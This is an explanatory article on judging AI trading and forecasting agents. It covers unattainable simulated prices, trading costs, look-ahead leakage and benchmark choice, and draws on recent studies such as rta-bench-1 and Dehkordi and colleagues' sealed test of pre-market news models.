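# Execution realism when evaluating AI trading and forecasting agents

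## How a claimed return or forecasting edge is measured

Execution realism is the degree to which a simulated trading record matches what a real account could have earned from the same decisions. It matters for AI agents because researchers mostly judge them in simulation. A trading agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots), that reads prices and news and decides what to buy and sell. A forecasting agent assigns probabilities to future events, and its makers may say that these beat the prices in a betting market. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents on their actual decisions, most often in a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have traded on past data. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit trading costs, and only 47 explained how a decision became a completed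 trade.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks stocks by their recent price rises, holds about ten of the leaders, and lets two LLM analysts adjust the weights and the cash reserve. In a replay of 12 March to 31 August 2026, three versions of the system gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, gained 14.8%.

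The same group also ran a paper account, which trades at live prices with simulated money and sends no orders to the market. It gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August, against 14.4% for SPY. Over the dates that the two records share, the replay finished 25.8 percentage points ahead of the account, partly because the account made no trades for seventeen sessions in March and April and later carried leftover positions. The account also ran on fixed rules, without the LLM analysts. The LLM system therefore has a replay return, the system without the LLM has a lower paper return, and neither has a real-money return.

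### Orders, prices and fills

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of offers waiting at each price. The prices and sell-side sizes in the order book below come from a worked example in Hasbrouck's (2018) finance lecture slides, *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)*. The buy-side sizes and the 20.01 line are invented.

| Side | Price (dollars) | Shares waiting |
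|---|---|---|
| Sell | 20.08 | 5,000 |
| Sell | 20.06 | 2,000 |
| Sell | 20.05 | 3,000 |
| Buy | 20.02 | 4,000 |
| Buy | 20.01 | 6,000 |

The bid is the highest price at which one can sell immediately, here 20.02. The ask is the lowest price at which one can buy immediately, here 20.05. The spread is the difference between them, and the mid-price is halfway, at 20.035. No one in this order book is offering to trade at the mid-price, though simulations often use it as the trade price.

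A market order trades immediately against orders already waiting, and its sender is called a taker. For example, an agent that sends a market order for 10,000 shares buys 3,000 at 20.05, then 2,000 at 20.06, then 5,000 at 20.08. Each of these trades is called a fill. The average price is 20.067, which is 3.2 cents above the mid-price, or about 16 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percent). Half the spread accounts for 1.5 of those cents, and the size of the order accounts for the other 1.7.

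A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. If nobody meets that price, the order waits in the order book and its sender is called a maker. Waiting avoids the cost of the spread, but the order may never be filled. In another of Hasbrouck's examples, Microsoft shares stand at 95.00 bid and 95.10 ask. A trader posts an order to buy at 95.00, but no seller accepts that price, and the shares end the day at 100. A simulation that counts this order as filled would record a false profit of 5 dollars a share.

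### Return, benchmark, alpha and the Sharpe ratio

Return is the change in a portfolio's value divided by its starting value. A return means little without a benchmark, which is the return of some simple alternative over the same dates. Whether an agent appears to have an edge depends largely on which benchmark is chosen. *CLQT* (2026), a test suite for portfolio agents, scores every run against eight benchmarks, including the S&P 500, a mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, an equal-weight portfolio of the stocks on the agent's own list, and a rule that buys recent winners.

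A claim about AI is also worth testing against the same system with the model switched off, as Jia and colleagues did. Without any LLM calls, their replay gained 56.4%. The return was 0.8 points lower when LLM analysts advised and 2.3 points higher when they also set the cash reserve, but both uncertainty intervals include zero. A rule that always held 5% in cash did about as well as the better of the two. The replays beat the market, but there is no sign that the language model was the reason.

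Exposure is the extent to which a portfolio moves with the market or with a known style, such as buying recent winners. Alpha is what remains of the return after subtracting what those exposures would have earned. Analysts usually estimate it with a regression:

agent's return − risk-free rate = α + β × (market return − risk-free rate) + style terms + noise

Here β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. If β is 1.5 and the market rises 14%, the portfolio should rise about 21% without any skill (ignoring the risk-free rate). Some papers use "alpha" more loosely. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), which describes an entry in a live trading competition, defines it as the agent's return minus the buy-and-hold return on the same asset, with no adjustment for exposure. The difference matters, as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found no statistically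 significant alpha in any of 91 runs.

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk by dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. Analysts annualise a daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. The paper account's Sharpe ratio was 1.46, lower than the 2.10 of the index fund SPY. At one point the account had lost 26.8% from its peak, against 6.3% for SPY.

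Many agent studies, including *When Agents Trade* (2025), set the risk-free rate to zero when calculating Sharpe ratios. If cash pays 4% and the portfolio's yearly standard deviation is 20%, this adds 0.2 to the ratio. Short test windows are a larger problem. For a modest Sharpe ratio, the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years observed. Over five and a half months, that is about 1.5, as large as the paper account's Sharpe ratio. Short windows help to explain figures like the 8.21 that *TradingAgents* (2024) reported for a few months of simulated trading in Apple shares.

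### Probabilities and the Brier score

A prediction-market contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders exchange it through the same kind of order book, and people read its price as a probability, so 0.62 stands for a 62% chance. The edge, meaning the expected profit per contract, for someone who buys at the ask is

edge = p − ask − fee

where p is the true probability. Suppose the bid is 0.60, the ask is 0.64 and an agent correctly puts the chance at 0.63. Against the mid-price of 0.62 the agent seems to have an edge of one cent. But buying costs 0.64, for an expected loss of one cent, and selling brings in 0.60, for an expected loss of three. The agent knows something the mid-price does not reflect and still has no trade to make.

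Forecasting tournaments score probabilities rather than trades, commonly with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecaster. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 on a fair coin and 0.0475 on an event with a 95% chance, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy. A comparison between two forecasters, or between a forecaster and the market, is fair when both answered the same questions at the same time.

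### What each kind of test leaves out

A backtest leaves out the market's reaction to the agent's orders and relies on its author's assumptions for every other part of execution. According to *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026), many studies assume without discussion that orders fill completely at the observed closing price. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) is a more careful simulator that replays real order books from prediction markets and charges maker and taker fees. It still does not model latency (the delay before an order arrives) or other traders' responses, and its first release covers only four episodes.

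A backtest of an LLM agent may also be unrealistic because the model may have read about the test period in training. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecast, and it is a particular concern in long simulations. In July 2026 JPMorgan strategists tested eight agents that shift money between stocks and bonds. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reported that all eight beat a 60/40 portfolio, but that the strategists warned this does not prove AI can consistently outperform markets. *AI基金经理更厉害*, a Chinese-language article by 李 on the same test, put the best agent's lead at 0.7 percentage points a year over twenty simulated years. A lead that small could disappear after correcting for costs or leakage.

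Paper trading removes most of the leakage problem, because the future has not happened yet when the agent decides. But its fills are still simulated. The orders never join the queue or move the price, so the broker's software has to estimate how they would have filled.

Live trading uses real orders and money, so its fills are not simulated, but the accounts are small and the record is often short. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers one fleet of 3,505 user-funded vaults that traded real cryptocurrency for only 21 days, and another made up mostly of 10,000-dollar paper accounts. A small account cannot show a strategy's capacity, which is the amount of money the strategy can trade before its own orders use up the edge.

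A forecasting tournament collects probabilities on open questions and scores them once the answers are known. The score does not account for prices, costs or the need for a counterparty. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, conclude from their survey of benchmarks that strong forecasting does not reliably lead to strong trading performance under live conditions.

### Implementation shortfall

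The gap between simulated and real results is called implementation shortfall. *The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) defined it as the return on a paper portfolio minus the return on the actual portfolio that tries to copy it. Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, credits Treynor with suggesting the comparison in 1981. He also reports that from 1979 to 1991 the paper portfolio of the Value Line investment newsletter returned 26.2% a year, while the real Value Line fund, which made the same trades slightly later, returned 16.1%. Over those twelve years, 1 dollar would have grown to about 16 in the paper portfolio and about 6 in the fund. The fund's running expenses probably explain some of that gap.

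The shortfall has five parts. Suppose an agent decides to buy 1,000 shares when the mid-price is 50.00. By the time its order arrives, the mid-price is 50.05 and the ask is 50.07. The agent buys 800 shares at an average of 50.10 and pays a fee of half a cent a share. The other 200 shares never fill, and the price then rises to 51.00.

| Part | Calculation | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 800 × (50.05 − 50.00) | 40 |
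| Spread | 800 × 0.02 | 16 |
| Market impact | 800 × (50.10 − 50.07) | 24 |
| Fees | 800 × 0.005 | 4 |
| Missed trades | 200 × (51.00 − 50.00) | 200 |
| Total shortfall | | 284 |

The agent made 1,000 dollars on paper but only 716 in the account. Slippage, the difference between the price assumed at the decision and the average price of the fill, covers delay, spread and impact, which here come to 10 cents a share. The CLQT suite, however, counts slippage separately from spread and impact. Hasbrouck (2015) notes in *Transaction costs* that practitioners now usually compute "implementation shortfall" order by order, by comparing the trade price with a benchmark price. This narrower version excludes commissions, delay and missed trades, so it would miss most of the 284-dollar difference in the example above.

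The split between decision and execution also depends on which moment counts as the decision. Hasbrouck's 2018 slides describe a trader who, on a fund manager's instructions, buys Microsoft at $65.49 and sells a few days later at $65.80, for a profit of 31 cents a share. Measured from the previous day's closing prices, the manager's decisions lost 5 cents and the trader's execution earned 36 cents. Measured from the opening prices on the days of the trades, the manager's decisions lost 70 cents and the trader's execution earned $1.01. Measuring an agent's execution cost therefore requires a timestamp for each decision.

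Jia and colleagues charge a flat 5 basis points per trade in their replays to cover all trading costs. That may be about right for a 100,000-dollar account in large US stocks, but it would be wrong for a much larger account or for small and thinly traded stocks.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to check first whether the agent could have traded at the prices it claims, and then to subtract the costs of spread, fees, delay and missed trades. These checks need little beyond a list of trades with times and a record of quotes. They can be enough to refute a claim, since an edge of 10 basis points a trade is smaller than the 16-basis-point cost in the order book above. Market impact comes next because it depends on how much money the claim is meant to cover. It grows roughly with the square root of order size, so a cost measured on a small account does not carry over to a large one.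 If the published description omits an assumption, evaluators can recalculate the result under several plausible ones.

Leakage occurs when a model's training data or inputs already contain the outcome it is supposed to forecast. It invalidates the result however good the net return looks, and unlike costs, it can't be corrected with a deduction. The leakage check comes after the cost checks only because it takes more effort. It requires the model's training cutoff (the date its training data end), the date of every input, and often a fresh run on later data.

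The last step is to correct for selection. The best result among many strategies partly reflects luck, and tools such as the deflated Sharpe ratio estimate how much. These tools should be applied to returns after costs, because a strategy that trades often may have the best return before costs and lose money after them. The correction also requires the number of strategies tried, which authors often leave out. Jia and colleagues published returns for eight policies under two rules about when to trade. The best of those sixteen results, a gain of 82.0%, came from a policy that holds no cash reserve and never calls a language model.

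## Checking that the price could have been had

A simulated trade should count only if the agent could have traded the stated quantity at the assumed price after getting the information and making its decision. To check this, an evaluator records four things for each trade: when the information became public, when the agent decided, when its order could first have reached the market, and which price the simulation assumed. The assumed price has to date from the order's arrival or later.

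The invented log below is for a stock that trades from 09:30 to 16:00 New York time and an account that cannot trade outside those hours.

| Information public | Agent decided | Order could arrive | Price assumed | Attainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 16:05 | Mon 16:06 | Tue 09:30 | Monday's close (16:00) | No |
| Tue 08:40 | Tue 08:42 | Tue 09:30 | Tuesday's open (09:30) | Yes |
| Tue 11:02 | Tue 11:03 | Tue 11:03 | Last trade, from 10:51 | No |
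| Tue 15:58 | Tue 15:59 | Tue 15:59 | Tuesday's close (16:00) | Probably not |

The last trade probably could not have been made, even though 16:00 comes after 15:59. Exchanges set the official closing price in an auction and stop accepting most orders for it several minutes beforehand.

Many logs and news archives give only a date, or a time without a time zone. The safe choice is to assume the later time. rta-bench-1, the trading simulator behind *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, treats a headline that has a date but no time as published at the end of that day. It treats a time without a zone as New York time, so a headline whose time was really in UTC appears a few hours late.

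### How simulations end up with unattainable prices

A common mistake is to fill an order at the closing price that produced the signal. Suppose a rule buys a stock when it closes above its 50-day average. Nobody knows whether the rule applies until the closing auction ends, when it is too late to trade at the closing price. A backtest that buys at that price anyway includes the overnight move to the next open in its returns. The usual fix is to fill at the next open. An agent that trades in the closing auction has to decide using a price from several minutes earlier, and its log should show that price.

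News backtests often make a related mistake by matching headlines to prices by calendar date. A headline from 16:05 on Monday is then paired with Monday's 16:00 close, and the strategy profits from news published five minutes after it bought. Companies release many earnings reports after the close, so the mistake affects some of the headlines that move prices most.

The mid-price is also unattainable, as the earlier order book showed. The last recorded trade price can be worse, because in a thinly traded stock it may be hours old. Suppose a small company's shares last traded at 11:00, for $10.00. Good news arrives at 14:00 and sellers raise their offers to $10.60, but nobody trades again that day. A data set built from trades still gives $10.00 as the close, and a backtest that buys at that price shows a 6% gain on a purchase that no seller would have accepted. Comparing each fill with the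 bid and ask at the same moment exposes both problems.

Revised data can also carry later information into an earlier decision. Companies and statistical agencies correct their figures months later, and news sites update running stories while keeping the original timestamp. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed such stories from their data, along with articles that explain a price move that has already happened. For comparison, they kept two sets of labels that a data vendor had added to the news after the fact. Models built on those labels scored highest in the final test, and the researchers treated these scores as an upper bound that later information may have inflated.

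A list of stocks can reflect information that was not available at the time of the simulated trades. rta-bench-1 uses 56 of today's largest US companies. An equal-weight portfolio of them returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the index fund SPY, because the list favours companies that stayed large.

### One headline rule, two sets of prices

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, from November 2026, measured the cost of these mistakes with a trading rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a stock and holds it for one day when a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook. After a miss or a cut, it sells short, selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall. The table gives the average profit per trade on headlines from 2026.

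| | Matched by date, traded from close to close | Replayed by publication time, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | 32.0 bp (444 trades) | −6.7 bp (458 trades) |
| The 178 headlines that came out after the close | 103.0 bp | −8.3 bp |

If each of the 178 evening headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the first column lost about 15 bp each. All of the profit came from headlines that nobody had seen when the assumed price was available.

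The two columns differ both in which headlines the trader sees and in the price it pays. A second experiment separated these effects by giving LLM agents the evening's headlines before they decided, but still filling their orders at the next open. In stocks with evening news, these decisions earned 0.00% more than SPY over five days. Measured from the close before the headlines, the same decisions earned 0.53%, though with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of only 1.5, below the usual significance threshold of 2. These agents gained nothing from seeing the news early without also getting the early price. An evaluator who has time to check only one column of the log should therefore check the assumed price.

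The same thing happens when headlines are split by type of news. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, sorted headlines from all three of the benchmark's test periods into 22 groups, one for good news and one for bad news in each of eleven types. Five of the groups had a significant next-day return when measured from the close on the date of the headline, including 0.79% after bad earnings news. None did when measured from the first open after the headline, and the return after bad earnings news was 0.08%.

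### What the agents earned in rta-bench-1

The full benchmark consists of 91 runs of six models from four vendors. They cover a rising market (January to November 2026), a falling one (2022), and a crash and rebound (2020). Each agent starts with 100,000 dollars, can hold up to ten of the 56 stocks, and decides after every fifth close. Its prompt contains only headlines published before that close, and its orders fill at the next open, with trading costs included.

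In 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1% in runs that hid company names and dates, while SPY returned 12.1%. A regression split each run's return into alpha and exposure to four factors: the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. In the median run, factor exposure made up 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their absolute size.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of daily returns leaves a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points on the yearly alpha. An agent with a true alpha of 10% a year would usually go undetected. The average alpha over all runs, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is more informative.

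The individual trades are even better evidence, because there are 9,101 of them. The benchmark compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. In a separate experiment with two of the models, agents that received no headlines earned about as much as those that did. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, well within the noise.

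These results come from small and mid-size models given a general-purpose prompt and public news about very large companies. We can infer little from them about the strongest current models or an agent with its own data.

The benchmark also checks its own software for leaks. The test takes a finished run, picks a cut-off day, and replaces every later price and headline with random ones. It then rebuilds the prompts, using the model's recorded replies. If any prompt up to the cut-off day changes, information from the future must have reached it.

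To test the check, the study planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs:

- evening headlines matched by date
- the next day's return in the prompt
- headline times four hours too early
- some headlines dated three days too early

The check missed 12 of the 48 leaks when the cut-offs were at fixed points in each period. All 12 were in the 2026 runs, where no cut-off fell on a day when the agent made a decision. With the cut-offs moved to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

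An agent could pass this check and still trade at impossible prices. A backtest that bases a decision on Monday's close and then buys at that close uses no future data, so its prompts would not change. The check would also miss a wrong timestamp in the news feed itself. It can therefore only supplement the trade log.

Correct timestamps do not help if the model remembers the period. In the study, GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without being given any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. However, its forecasts were no better when the prompt included the real company names, so this memory probably did little for its trading.

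### News from before the open

Dehkordi and colleagues studied news that comes out before the stock market opens, also in November 2026. Their test protocol, OLIVIA, has six safeguards, whose initials form the name:

- **O**ne-time unblinding: they opened the final test data once.
- **L**ook-ahead-free states: every input carries the time at which it became known.
- **I**dentity masking: they removed company names, people, dates and price moves from the news.
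- **V**alidation-only selection: they chose models and settings on earlier data.
- **I**mmutable plan: they fixed the hypotheses and code before the final test.
- **A**udit trail: they logged every variant they tried.

They applied the protocol to decision models, which return probabilities for set questions instead of writing text. One was Laya-Fin, an open-weight model they had trained further on news and returns from 2024 and 2025, and three others were commercial. At 09:15 each model read the masked news published about S&P 500 companies since the previous close and forecast how each stock would do relative to the market and its sector. A trade on that forecast would enter at the official opening price.

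The study's central step is to split each day's return at the open:

1 + close-to-close return = (1 + overnight return) × (1 + return after the open)

For example, a stock closes at 100.00, opens the next day at 103.00 and closes at 103.50. A close-to-close backtest records a 3.5% gain. Someone who reads the news at 09:15 and buys at the open earns about 0.5%.

The forecasts are scored by their information coefficient (IC), the daily correlation between the stocks' ranking by forecast and their ranking by actual move, averaged over all days. Zero means no relation, and a dependable 0.05 counts as good in stock forecasting. The table shows the ICs in the final test, from January to July 2026.

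| Model | IC with the overnight move | IC with the move after the open |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 0.074 to 0.077 | −0.001 to 0.002 |
| Laya-Fin | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Laya, before the extra training | 0.037 | −0.017 |

The commercial models interpreted the news accurately, but the opening price already reflected that information. None of the ICs with the price move after the open was significant. A close-to-close backtest would have hidden this, because over the full day the commercial models had significant ICs of 0.039 to 0.044.

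Even the overnight figure probably overstates what the models forecast. Pre-market trading starts at 04:00, so part of the overnight move had happened by 09:15. One commercial model had an IC of 0.115 when the latest article came out between 08:00 and 09:15, but 0.024 when it came out before 04:00. The study did not measure how much of the move was left between 09:15 and the open, so it does not show whether an agent trading before the open could have earned anything.

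### The sealed test

Dehkordi and colleagues kept the 2026 prices locked until they had frozen their plan and code. They recorded a cryptographic hash of both, which would change if anyone edited the files, and the lock released the test results only if the hash still matched.

Laya-Fin had looked convincing before it was tested on the sealed data. Its IC with the full-day move was 0.055 in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.065 in the fourth. Its fourth-quarter IC with the move after the open, the part a trader could have earned, was 0.054, with a t-statistic of 2.89. On the sealed data, the full-day IC fell to 0.020 and the after-open IC to 0.010, and neither was significant. Every model with a clearly positive IC in the fourth quarter of 2025 did worse in 2026. Some of Laya-Fin's fall was to be expected, since the researchers had chosen it for its high fourth-quarter score.

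A later, exploratory analysis found that the signal had held up on days when companies reported earnings. Even on those days, one commercial model had an IC of 0.238 with the overnight move but only 0.034 with the move after the open. A strategy that bought and sold short at the open on Laya-Fin's forecasts and closed its positions at the end of the day would have lost money if each trade cost more than about 0.5 bp.

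Removing company names did not make the news anonymous. In 400 tests, each model had to pick the company behind a masked news summary from four candidates. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, while a guess based only on how much news each candidate had was right 28% of the time. All the commercial models came out in October 2026, after the test period ended, so their training data may include it. But contamination probably doesn't explain the main result, because memory of the period should also have helped with the move after the open, where the commercial models had no success. Restoring the names also barely changed the one score that the researchers retested, from 0.026 to 0.029.

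### A drift that some traders could have caught

Earlier work did find a profit after the open. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price. Their portfolio buys the stocks with good news and sells short those with bad news. The 2025 revision covers 4,123 US stocks from October 2021 to May 2024, all after the model's training cutoff.

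For overnight news, the portfolio gained an average of 3.06% a day between the previous close and the open. Lopez-Lira and Tang state that nobody could have traded this part without seeing the headlines early. The portfolio gained another 0.34% between the open and the close. About nine tenths of the gain came before an ordinary trader could act.

The timing of the remaining tenth holds up. For news from the morning of the trade, they used only headlines published by 09:00, which leaves half an hour to process them. They assumed fills in the opening and closing auctions, where everyone trades at a single price, so there is no spread. They also found that prices kept drifting until the close after headlines published during the trading day, but they rejected this result as impractical because a trader could not have known in the morning how many more headlines would come, and so how much money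 to put on each.

The strategy earns 34 bp a day after the open, but it turns over about 190% of the portfolio's value each day. A cost of 20 bp per round trip (a purchase and the later sale) therefore takes about 38 bp a day, more than the strategy earns. At 10 bp per round trip, it still more than doubled its money over the sample.

| | Lopez-Lira and Tang | *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* | Dehkordi and colleagues |
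|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2021 to May 2024 | 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026 | Sealed test, January to July 2026 |
| Stocks | 4,123, of all sizes | 56 of the largest | S&P 500 members |
| Result after the open | 34 bp a day before costs | No type of news had a significant next-day return | IC of about zero |

Company size is the best-supported explanation for the difference. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's regressions, the gap in drift between good and bad news was about 98 bp for small companies and 17 bp for the rest. The largest third of companies had no drift after bad news. The two newer studies cover only large companies, where the older study also found little drift. But the drift was not limited to tiny companies. Without small and low-priced stocks, the strategy still gained over 300% before costs, compared with about 700% for the full sample.

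Time probably matters too. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. According to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira thought the basic version had probably stopped working already but might do better in less efficient markets. But time cannot be the whole explanation, because rta-bench-1 includes 2022, when the GPT-4 strategy did well.

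The choice of news feed could account for some of the rest. Lopez-Lira and Tang found no significant drift after earnings reports or clinical trial results, but they found drift of 26 bp after share dealings by company insiders and 34 bp after presentations at healthcare conferences. A feed made up mostly of earnings news would show little drift even for the same companies. Timestamps also differ between feeds, and a feed that stamps stories too early makes the drift look larger than it was.

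Speed explains little of the disagreement, since all three studies measure returns from the opening price, but it could still matter for a faster agent. Using hourly prices for ten large stocks in 2026, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that a stock moved 0.40% relative to SPY, in the direction of the news, in about the first hour after an earnings or outlook headline. A trade made after that hour earned another 0.41% by the next day's close, after costs. This later gain is at least as large as the drift Lopez-Lira and Tang found, but with only 143 events and a t-statistic of 1.1, the data can neither confirm a drift in large stocks nor rule one out.

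To separate the effect of company size from that of the time period, researchers would need to run the same headline strategy on 2026 news for small and large companies separately. Anyone evaluating a new claim about a news-reading agent can similarly ask for returns measured from the first market open after each headline, broken down by company size, with the most recent year shown on its own.

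## Charging for spread, fees, delay and missed trades

A return measured at attainable prices still has to cover the cost of trading. For an order small enough to fill at the best quoted price, that cost comes from the spread, fees, delay, holding the position, and orders that never fill. Larger orders also move the price, which needs a separate cost estimate.

### The cost of a round trip

A taker buys at the ask and later sells at the bid, so each half of a round trip costs half the spread plus a fee. In basis points of the position's value, the total for a small order is

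round-trip cost = 2 × (half-spread + fee) + price movement during the delay + holding cost

Suppose an agent reacts to bad news by selling a $50 stock short, planning to buy it back at a fixed time the next day. The bid and the ask are each one cent from the mid-price, the broker charges half a cent a share each way, and the price falls 1.5 cents before the order arrives. The share lender charges 3.65% a year.

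| Part | Calculation | Cost (bp) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spread, entry and exit | 2 × 1 cent | 4 |
| Fee, entry and exit | 2 × 0.5 cents | 2 |
| Price movement before entry | 1.5 cents | 3 |
| Borrowing the shares for a day | 3.65% ÷ 365 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

The delay is counted only once because it costs money only when the agent trades on information. It sells on news that is pushing the price down, so waiting means selling at a lower price. It buys back at a fixed time, when the price is as likely to move in its favour as against it.

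Slippage includes the half-spread and the delay, so adding a separate spread charge counts the spread twice, unless "slippage" refers only to the delay.

Holding costs are easy to overlook. Crypto traders often use perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date. Every few hours, traders on one side pay those on the other, which keeps the contract's price close to the coin's. A position that pays 1 bp in funding every eight hours loses about 11% of its value over a year, even if the agent never trades. *AutoQuant* (Deng, 2025) simulated strategies on four of these contracts and found that backtests with no costs, or with fees alone, looked materially better than runs that also included funding and slippage.

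No single cost figure suits every market. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that the effective spread, which compares trade prices with the mid-price, averaged just over 3 bp in large and mid-sized UK stocks in late 2015. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reports a median spread of 392 bp before basketball games and 1,031 bp during them on Polymarket, a prediction market. A flat charge of 5 or 10 bp might be reasonable for the stocks but far too low for the basketball contracts.

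### Break-even cost and yearly drag

The break-even cost is the round-trip cost at which a strategy earns nothing. It equals the average profit before costs divided by the value of the position. An evaluator can calculate it without estimating the true costs, and then ask whether anyone could have traded that cheaply.

For a whole portfolio, the break-even cost per round trip is the yearly return before costs divided by the number of times the agent replaces the portfolio each year. An agent that earns 30% a year before costs and replaces everything each weekday makes about 260 round trips a year, so it breaks even at 11.5 bp. An agent with the same return and 12 round trips a year breaks even at 250 bp. By the same arithmetic, Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline strategy breaks even at about 18 bp (34 bp a day ÷ 1.9 round trips a day).

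The yearly drag is the number of round trips times the cost of each. At 10 bp each, 260 round trips cost 26 percentage points a year. With compounding, the account ends the year about 23% smaller than it would have been without costs. Some authors count both purchases and sales as turnover, while others count only one side. Turnover that includes both should be multiplied by the cost of a single trade, and one-sided turnover by the cost of a round trip. Using the wrong cost doubles or halves the drag.

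*AGENTICAITA* (Letteri, 2026) recalculates one trading result under several costs. Three LLM agents made 139 simulated trades in crypto perpetual futures over five days in April 2026, with an average position of $188. They lost $15.07 before costs. Round-trip costs of 4, 10 and 20 bp raise the loss to $25.50, $41.16 and $67.25. The trades lost about 6 bp each before costs, so no reduction in fees could have made them profitable. The paper's formula for round-trip cost includes the fee and the half-spread only once each, but a taker pays both twice.

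### What costs did to published predictors

Finance researchers have run this check on many strategies that use public data to predict stock returns. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2015) covers 23 of the best-known ones, using data from the 1960s or 1970s to the early 2010s. Each strategy buys the stocks that a signal ranks highest and sells short those it ranks lowest. The cost estimates assume a small trader who uses only market orders. The table gives monthly results for five of the strategies, in percent. Turnover is the share of each side, long or short, that the strategy replaces in a month.

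| Strategy | Return before costs | Turnover | Cost | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (cheap relative to book value) | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Momentum (the past year's winners) | 1.33 | 34.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Earnings surprises | 0.72 | 35.1 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Industry momentum (last month's best industries) | 0.93 | 90.1 | 1.22 | −0.29 |
| Short-run reversals (last month's losers) | 0.37 | 90.9 | 1.65 | −1.28 |

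Before costs, industry momentum looks twice as good as value, but after costs it loses money. All six strategies with turnover above 90% a month cost more than 1% a month to trade. Four of them lost money, and the other two made small gains that were not statistically significant.

These versions trade more than they need to. The most effective remedy Novy-Marx and Velikov tested was a stricter rule for buying a stock than for keeping it. For example, a strategy might buy a stock when it enters the top tenth of the ranking and sell only when it drops out of the top fifth. With such rules, most strategies with monthly turnover below 50% stayed profitable, but only two of those above 50% did. An LLM agent that revises its whole portfolio at each decision could use the same remedy.

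In slides from a talk, Chen (2019) applied similar arithmetic to the average published strategy. Subtracting trading costs (30% turnover times a 111 bp spread) from a return of 30 bp a month leaves a loss of 3 bp a month. The spread is wide partly because these portfolios give tiny stocks the same weight as large ones.

A later study lowered trading costs wherever it could and still found little left. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, built portfolios from 204 published predictors and deducted half the effective spread at each entry and exit. The average portfolio's return shrank in stages:

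| What the average includes | Return (bp a month) |
|---|---|
| The original study's period, before costs | 68 |
| The same period, after costs | 44 |
| Only the years after publication, after costs | 9 |
| Only the years after publication and after 2005, after costs | 4 |

Costs account for 24 of the 64 bp that disappeared. The rest disappeared as the predictors weakened, either because investors learned of them or because the original results were partly luck. The 4 bp excludes share-borrowing fees, which average 10 to 20 bp a month. The strongest predictors earned at most about 10 bp a month after an adjustment for luck, and the best of several methods for combining predictors earned about 20 bp.

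The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Novy-Marx and Velikov chose strong predictors, and most of their data come from before 2006, when predictors worked better. Their cost estimates were, if anything, too high for recent years, since Chen and Velikov found that estimates based on daily prices, like those in the older study, overstate spreads by about 25 to 50 bp after 2005.

Chen and Velikov do not rule out profitable strategies, and cite a more complex model that earned 210 bp a month after costs from 1991 to 2014 when it could trade very small stocks. But an agent that buys recent winners, as Jia and colleagues' system does, is trading a published predictor, whose historical return before costs is a poor guide to what the agent will earn.

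### How late a language-model agent arrives

An LLM agent's latency is the total time it takes for the feed to deliver a story, the agent to next check the feed, the model calls to finish, and the order to reach the exchange.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 LLM trading systems. All had delays from running the model and fetching data, and ten also had delays from agents exchanging messages. TradingAgents, the most widely used, takes more than four minutes per decision. According to the review, latency is typically below a tenth of a second for algorithmic trading and about ten seconds for systems that trade daily or every few days.

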